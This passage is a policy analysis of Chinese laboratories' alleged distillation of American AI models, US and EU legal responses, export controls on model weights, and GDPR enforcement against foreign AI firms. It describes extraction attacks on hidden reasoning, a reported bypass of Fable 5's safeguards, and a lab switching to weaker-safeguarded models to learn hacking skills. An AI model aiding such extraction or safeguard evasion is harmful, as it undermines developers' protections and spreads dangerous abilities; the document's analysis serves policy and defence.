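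The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's awareness. They listed the American models that several of the firms had allegedly used, and called distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' development strategy.

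Some details in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason to treat the lists with some care, though they do not refute the main charge.

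In a September publication, Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passing off the answers as their own models' work, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests exposed customers' private data to an American company, including surveillance footage that Anthropic thinks came from someone linked to China's military. Beijing may care more about the exposure than about the copying.

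On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, dating back to early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core part of the effort to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The disclosure does not seem to have discouraged Chinese laboratories. A few weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to distilling GPT-6 Astra, released in early September.

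### China's answer, and what outsiders can check

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry had said in July that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies under this pretext, according to Chen and Li. Moonshot did not reply before publication to Johnson's request for comment on the July accusation.

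Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

China's ministry defends distillation in general, while Anthropic and the American agencies object to fake accounts, stolen credentials and violations of terms of service. Calling the technique neutral does not answer that objection. The charge of double standards is stronger, because American companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission, and are still defending lawsuits over it.

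Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The account records belong to companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and any intelligence the agencies hold is secret. The Chinese papers that Reuters found are independent evidence, since they openly describe training on American models' answers. They show that the practice is common, but their numbers are only in the thousands, so they don't confirm Anthropic's totals.

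### How much of a Chinese model comes from distillation

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Published research has not settled how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Anthropic said its own experiments had found significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. These findings support the view that the answers are valuable, but Anthropic gave no figures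 from which to estimate how much weaker Qwen or Kimi would be without them. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

The White House memorandum made a more limited claim. Kratsios described distilled products as appearing to perform comparably on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A student trained on a narrow set of answers can do well on similar test questions and worse elsewhere. The researchers in Shanghai also warned that a developer who relies too heavily on distillation has to wait for someone else's breakthrough.

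A student can also overtake its teacher in one area if the developer combines several teachers or adds its own reinforcement learning. Distillation has most likely helped Chinese developers stay within several months of the frontier at low cost, and their own research probably explains much of the rest of their progress. Testing this would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer used answers from American models, and nobody has published such a comparison.

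### Contracts, computer crime and trade secrets

An American company can sue a customer who breaks its terms, but it could collect little from a Chinese laboratory with no American property. Alibaba is an exception because it has property there. A laboratory that buys through a reseller may also never have agreed to the terms, so the company would first have to prove who was behind the account. In practice the penalty is a closed account, and Just Security reports that after Anthropic closed accounts in one campaign, others replaced them within hours.

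The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not violate the Act. A laboratory that opened an account in its own name and trained on the answers would therefore probably commit no crime under this law. Using a stolen access key would be a crime under it, and paying with a stolen card is fraud whatever the answers are for. So prosecutors have their strongest case against the resellers, though many of them are also in China.

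Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer that a company sells to millions of customers fits this definition poorly, and the law allows a buyer to learn how a product works by studying it. A model's hidden reasoning fits better because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold and encrypt it. The law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. No American court appears to have decided whether a model's reasoning qualifies as a trade secret.

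The same uncertainty weakens the 2022 act that the Treasury used against the start-up built on stolen Google documents, because the act covers only the theft of trade secrets. Officials could test it on the extraction of hidden reasoning, where the case for trade-secret theft is stronger than it is for ordinary answers. The act would still have little effect on a laboratory that keeps its money in yuan.

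### Would the Entity List help?

Two of the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude's answers in 2026, Z.AI and SenseTime, were already on the Entity List. Z.AI used Claude directly, while SenseTime bought saved exchanges from data vendors. A listing doesn't stop either practice. The threat of being listed might matter more to a company that isn't yet on the list, but the administration's decision not to list DeepSeek for now has weakened that threat.

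Listing the resellers has similar limits. A reseller needs accounts rather than American goods, and it can reopen under a new name. Listing one could still help if it led American cloud platforms, which have a great deal to lose, to refuse to deal with it.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill on distillation in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April by 43 votes to 0. U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is the text as introduced. It would not ban distillation outright. Instead, it would have the government identify who is doing it and give officials the option of punishing them:

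- **Assessment.** Within 180 days of the act becoming law, the State Department would determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
- **Public list.** The department would publish the attackers' names, and Commerce would report to Congress every year for three years.
- **Entity List.** The committee that decides on listings would have to vote on certain attackers and account suppliers, and on companies they own by half or more.
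- **Sanctions.** The President could block the property of the entities identified, but would not have to.

The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed model's abilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The queries must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose without seeing inside the Chinese laboratory, from the volume and timing of the queries, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

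Breaking the terms of service would be enough by itself to meet the definition. Developers write those terms, so they would help decide which foreign companies the government may sanction. The definition also covers any foreign entity, not only Chinese ones, so a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers without permission would fall under it.

The Entity List provision seems weaker than it first appears because, read literally, it requires a vote only on entities that officials identify after completing the first assessment. The vote must take place within 210 days of enactment, and the first assessment can take 180, so the vote might have to cover as little as one month of new findings. The six companies in the September advisory could escape it if they stopped in time. That may be deliberate, since the chance to avoid punishment gives companies a reason to change.

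In June, Huizenga offered the bill again as an amendment to other legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) keeps most of the text but puts Commerce in charge of the assessment and the list. The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026, and it was not among the three chip measures in the House's final defence bill.

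Just Security values the bill mainly for the evidence it would produce. A regular government assessment could show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which the victims' own disclosures cannot show. Just Security also reports that cloud providers are concerned about the cost of checking their customers.

### What the companies can do themselves

The companies are already acting against distillation without waiting for Congress. Anthropic uses software to look for patterns that ordinary customers do not produce, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests targeting one of the model's skills. It can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and it tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation before it acts.

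Tracing links between accounts can reduce wrongful bans. Suppose one in every 1,000 accounts belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If the company banned every flagged account, more than nine in ten bans would be mistaken. If it could instead link 500 accounts through shared payment details and timing, it could close them all with little risk of a mistake.

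Closing accounts only delays distillers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Making the answers less useful to distillers may work better. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and since the release of Fable 5.1, new accounts cannot alter the earlier parts of a conversation in ways that distillers had used to expose the reasoning. The American agencies suggested going further and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. That would spoil their training data, but honest customers flagged by mistake would also get wrong or worse answers.

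The best-documented case of a defence that worked involves Z.AI, though only Anthropic's account of it is public. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to use Fable to teach its model hacking skills, but eventually gave up because of Fable's strong safeguards in that field. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's leading model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker. One company's defences can therefore push a distiller towards its competitors.

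Closing that gap requires American laboratories to warn each other quickly about suspicious accounts. Several of them share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that they were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Just Security argues that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Such guidance would cost little and would not need Beijing's cooperation.

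The surest protection against distillation is to keep a model from the general public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected users, but it would lose most of its customers if it restricted every model this way.

### Why GLM-5.5 is late

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It had not done so by 26 November, when The Business Times reported that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new restrictions on rented computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The explanation came from one unnamed person, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

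There are other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a training run of that size can go wrong in many ways. Z.AI was also short of computing power for part of the year. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, so the company is still improving its models.

Still, if American action against distillation caused any of the delay, the companies deserve most of the credit. Washington appears not to have penalised any Chinese laboratory for distillation by late November, when the data-centre rule had been in force for only a week. Public accusations had not deterred the laboratories either. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and more than 12 million in two weeks of July, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The government mostly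 contributed information, such as the September advisory, and the companies had supplied much of the evidence.

The defences protect only the models American companies run on their own servers. Just Security cites research on how abilities a few Chinese laboratories extract can spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases. A developer that has never sent Claude a question can download Kimi K3 and learn from it instead.

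## Published model weights and the limits of controlling information

In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights, or trained parameters, of Kimi K3. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so they fit on one portable drive and can be downloaded in about three hours over a one-gigabit connection. Nobody can now recall the downloaded copies. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country.

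### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the US State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. It gave quick approval mainly to mass-market products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as much work to find by trying every value.

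The best-known case involved Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free strong-encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then foreigners had been using PGP for more than four years. US export rules did not restrict printed books, so in 1997 supporters exported the source code of a newer version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

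Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms.

The export controls also faced First Amendment challenges. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and was a graduate student when his dispute with the State Department began. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him, holding that programmers use source code to express ideas and that officials could not require a licence to publish it unless the licensing process had firm deadlines and prompt court review. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In April 2000 another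 appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

The Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, relaxed them in January 2000. Companies could then export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they told the government where to find it.

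The export controls on encryption had some effect while they lasted. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so many foreign users had weak protection for years. But some web servers kept accepting the weak "export-grade" keys long after 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use them to break into otherwise secure connections, including Americans' connections.

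Foreign programmers could replace American encryption software fairly cheaply, because the mathematics was public and a small team could write the code. A frontier model is much harder to replace, since training one takes thousands of advanced chips. That is the main reason to think controls on weights might last longer than controls on encryption did.

### What American law leaves out

BIS has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But the EAR does not cover software and technology that are already "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing them further, for example on an open website. Weights that anyone can download and share fit this definition well, though it may not cover weights that a developer releases only to approved applicants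 or under terms that forbid redistribution.

The exclusion for published information is part of a regulation, so BIS can narrow it. It did so in 2020 for files that tell a 3D printer how to make a gun, which stay under the EAR even when someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for weights above some level of capability. An American developer that wanted to publish such a model would then need a licence, and would probably challenge the rule in court.

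Bernstein's argument would only partly help that developer, because people don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks, the way programmers read source code. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, another appeals court held that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A judge might therefore accept a narrow rule against publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a licensing system with no published standard and no deadline would be harder to defend. No American court appears to have decided how the First Amendment applies to model weights.

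Sanctions law also exempts some information. Since 1988 IEEPA has barred the President from regulating the import or export of "informational materials" such as books and films, and in 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover any format. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. An American start-up that downloads Kimi K3 could argue that the exemption also covers the model's weights. OFAC interprets the exemption narrowly and generally requires the material to exist already. Published weights meet that requirement, but a paid subscription to Moonshot's service probably does not, because the model writes each answer on request. The government could also argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a book.

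A ruling about cryptocurrency bears on whether a published model is still its developer's property. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace payments. OFAC blocked it in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it. Part of the service consists of small programs that run automatically on the Ethereum network, and its developers had permanently given up the power to change them. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC had exceeded its authority under IEEPA (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). IEEPA lets the government block property, and the court held that these programs were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC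 Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, 2024). OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025.

If OFAC blocked Moonshot, a Texas company still running a copy of Kimi K3 that it had already downloaded could argue that Moonshot can no longer stop anyone from using the file. But developers usually publish weights under a licence, which is a claim to own them. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the court's reasoning would seem not to apply where someone keeps control of the software. The Fifth Circuit's decision also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

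Even a broad reading of the ruling would protect the file but not its developers. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that the Justice Department kept its power to prosecute. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Similarly, OFAC could still block Moonshot's bank accounts and its paid service.

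### The rule on weights that nobody had to obey

American export rules first covered model weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a third of the total in the frontier run on 100,000 H100s. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse outside a group of 18 allies. Companies based in the United States and those allies could use an exception to the licence requirement if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still query the models over the internet.

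BIS explained that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. The more places that hold a copy, the greater the risk. If 20 data centres each had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing the weights to a thief, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18 per cent. With five data centres it would be 5 per cent. (The 1 per cent is an invented figure.)

BIS did not restrict published model weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and thought that for the time being the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model, reasoning that there would be little point in stealing a closed model when a stronger one was free.

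A Chinese company could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a good model. If matching the best open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations, an American company could send a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations anywhere that other rules allowed.

Under the rule, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over closed weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR. A Beijing laboratory that had trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own office in Singapore, but could have published them online without one. BIS would have been unlikely to detect the transfer to Singapore.

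Nobody ever had to comply with ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, but BIS announced shortly before then that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

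On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes it as requiring "an individually-validated license" before any export. The requirement included deemed exports, meaning releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

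Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on Commerce's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and its power to address the risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

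The letter also treated answering a question over the internet as releasing the model, which contradicted BIS's own opinions on remote use. BIS did not rely on this theory in its November rule on data centres.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, and the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) credited Anthropic with "significant progress". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, and to work with the government on future releases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement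 back. One customer with staff in Canada had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the case was still pending when the restrictions ended.

The order may have done little for security even while it was in force. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked on 18 June whether unrestricted open-weight models had similar abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners who lost access to the American model for 18 days could have found the same vulnerabilities with a Chinese one.

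Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July, saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported.

### Keeping weights in, and stopping foreigners from publishing

The order worked on Anthropic because both models were closed. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late, because an "is informed" letter covers only items subject to the EAR, and published software is not subject to them.

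Before publication, a government can do much more. Anthropic's staff, offices and biggest customers are in the United States, so it had strong reasons to obey, and it did so within hours. A rule that forbade American companies to publish their strongest models, or to store the weights in risky places, would probably work the same way. It would not stop spies from stealing the weights, but it could require companies to guard them better. However, if American companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI had to stop publishing open-weight models while Chinese companies carried on, foreign users who wanted to run a model themselves would mostly build on Chinese ones.

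The US government has no comparable control over Moonshot, which can publish model weights from Beijing without an American licence. The government could press Hugging Face, an American company that runs the most popular site for sharing models, to remove them. Moonshot could then use ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, and people who had already downloaded the weights could share them. The United States could also forbid Americans to use the model, but it would remain available everywhere else.

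The Chinese government could stop Moonshot from publishing its model weights, or Moonshot could stop for commercial reasons. In 2025, Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen3-Max model private, so customers had to pay Alibaba to use it. Companies that need more revenue may well make the same choice.

### The effect on the next model

Supporters of chip controls argue that the next model matters most, because a published model does not improve by itself and rivals soon overtake it. BIS argued in its 2025 rule that foreign states could not produce their own comparable weights without thousands of advanced chips. Moonshot's reported forecast of longer gaps between releases without overseas computing power supports this argument, and fewer releases would mean fewer models to download.

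Running a large model takes chips too. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3's weights at four bits per parameter takes at least 18. A small research team could rent that many, but serving millions of users would take far more. Chip controls therefore limit how widely a Chinese company can offer its own model, even though they cannot stop anyone from copying it.

Sanctions that kept foreign investors away from a developer would probably do more damage than cutting off its income abroad. In the first half of 2026, Z.AI spent more than twice its revenue on research, so investors were paying for its next model. Developers that publish weights also give up some income, because any cloud company can run the model, subject to the licence, and keep most of what its customers pay.

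The weakness of the argument is that a strong model becomes available worldwide if just one developer publishes its weights. Suppose six Chinese companies are trying to release a strong open-weight model in a given year, and controls give each a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the chances were independent, the probability that all six failed would be less than 2 per cent. The true figure would be higher because the companies share the same chip shortage, but controls would still have to slow all six to stop open-weight models from improving.

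Delay can still help defenders. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Based on Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, a Chinese model of similar ability might appear around January 2027. If its developer published it, neither government could withdraw it. If controls delayed the model by three months, defenders would have until about April to find and fix flaws with American models. This estimate is rough because the gap in hacking ability may differ from the gap in general ability.

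## Fines, bans and conditions on market access

A government cannot recall a published model, but it can set the terms on which anyone sells it domestically. The government does not act through a supplier or bank, so the access at risk in the earlier condition for when a company complies is the developer's own sales in that country.

If a developer makes a profit of €300 million a year in the European Union and would have to spend €40 million to meet the EU's rules (both figures are invented), it will probably comply. Users elsewhere may benefit too, because a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities once rather than separately for each country. If its European profit were only €5 million, leaving would be cheaper than complying. The EU would then have no market access left to withdraw, and the developer could go on training any model it liked.

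Developers can also withhold some products from a market while offering others. In 2024 the American company Meta refused to let anyone based in the EU license its Llama models that can read images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It continued to license its text models there.

### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Because the Act regulates the EU's own market, its claim over foreign companies is much less disputed than the American claim over re-exported goods.

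Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The frontier run calculated earlier, on 100,000 H100s, is 30 times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was probably below it, since 2.8 million chip-hours at 40 per cent efficiency come to about 4 × 10^24 operations.

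A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it sells there. The representative keeps the documents and answers the authorities' questions.

Providers that publish their weights under a free licence need neither a representative nor the technical documentation, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which probably include Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Some Chinese licences may also not count as free. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the European Commission's guidelines do not count licences with such conditions as free.

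A developer can avoid the provider's duties by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the same guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on those duties, so the cost of compliance moves to that company, for example from a developer in Beijing to its customer in Berlin.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can investigate, order changes and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can also obtain access to a model to test it (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026) and restrict a model's access to the EU market (The Next Web). Models that were on sale before August 2025, such as the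 original versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. Z.AI, whose revenue was $142 million in the first half of 2026, could face a fine of at most €15 million, less than half of one per cent of the $4 billion it raised from investors in July. The Commission might not be able to collect the fine if the company had no property in Europe.

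The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model, or restricted one, in the first four months. Most of the large American developers have cooperated so far. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the obligations. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

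The Commission may deal with companies it cannot reach by turning to the platforms that distribute their apps. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, with fines of up to €35 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission has begun asking Google, Apple and Meta what part their platforms play in distributing such apps. These three companies have a great deal of European business to lose, wherever an app's maker is based.

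### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a longer record against foreign companies. It applies to companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Clearview AI, an American company, has tested the law's limits. It says it has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet, and it sells police forces a tool for searching them by face.

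| Country | Date | Penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid |

Clearview's EU penalties come to €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms, found in April 2025 that the company had paid none of this, and there is no public sign that it has paid since. The second French penalty, of €5.2 million, punished Clearview for ignoring the first decision. Privacy Laws & Business' *France’s DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million* explains that the regulator had threatened €100,000 for each day of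 delay, so the penalty covers 52 days.

Greek officials could not deliver their decision against Clearview. They sent it through the Greek consulate in New York, but nobody collected it. Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect European administrative fines. The company says it has no EU customers, so a ban on selling there would not reduce its revenue.

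Regulators and campaigners have therefore looked for others to pressure. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview could lead to heavy penalties, and investigated whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. If the complaint succeeds, the managers could face arrest when they travel to Europe, which may worry them more than a fine.

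The UK is the only country where Clearview has contested its fine. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no jurisdiction because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside on 6 October 2025. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges held that monitoring behaviour can include automatically collecting and sorting data for someone else to use later. They also held that the law covers a company whose data processing is related to its customers' monitoring. They returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal against the fine.

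Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued an order to delete data could end its business. That is plausible, because its former chief executive said the company could not tell from a photo whether someone was French. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the ICO wins, the ruling would confirm that British law covers Clearview, but the ICO would still have to collect the fine from an American company.

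Companies with large European offices cannot ignore regulators in this way, but they can delay payment. Ireland's privacy regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, because a court has to confirm each fine before it is payable, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

### OpenAI and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users, so it improved its privacy notices and let people opt out of having their data used for training. The Garante lifted the ban within weeks. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

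On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to do so, and had removed its app from Italian app stores. It also claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, records that the website still worked and that registered users could still log in. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

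DeepSeek obeyed the order only in part. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website stayed available. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, found the order still in force a year later. DeepSeek did not appoint an EU representative until late May 2025. Berlin's privacy authority instead sent Apple and Google formal notices about the app under another EU law.

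Meanwhile DeepSeek was cooperating with Italy's competition regulator, which had complained that the company did not warn users clearly enough that its models could invent facts. The regulator closed the case in December 2025 in return for binding promises of better warnings, according to the legal blog GALA. DeepSeek risks a fine of up to about $11.6 million if it breaks them (The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*). It made these promises even though it had said it never entered the Italian market. The warnings were cheap to provide, whereas resolving the Garante's objection to storing data in China would have cost much more.

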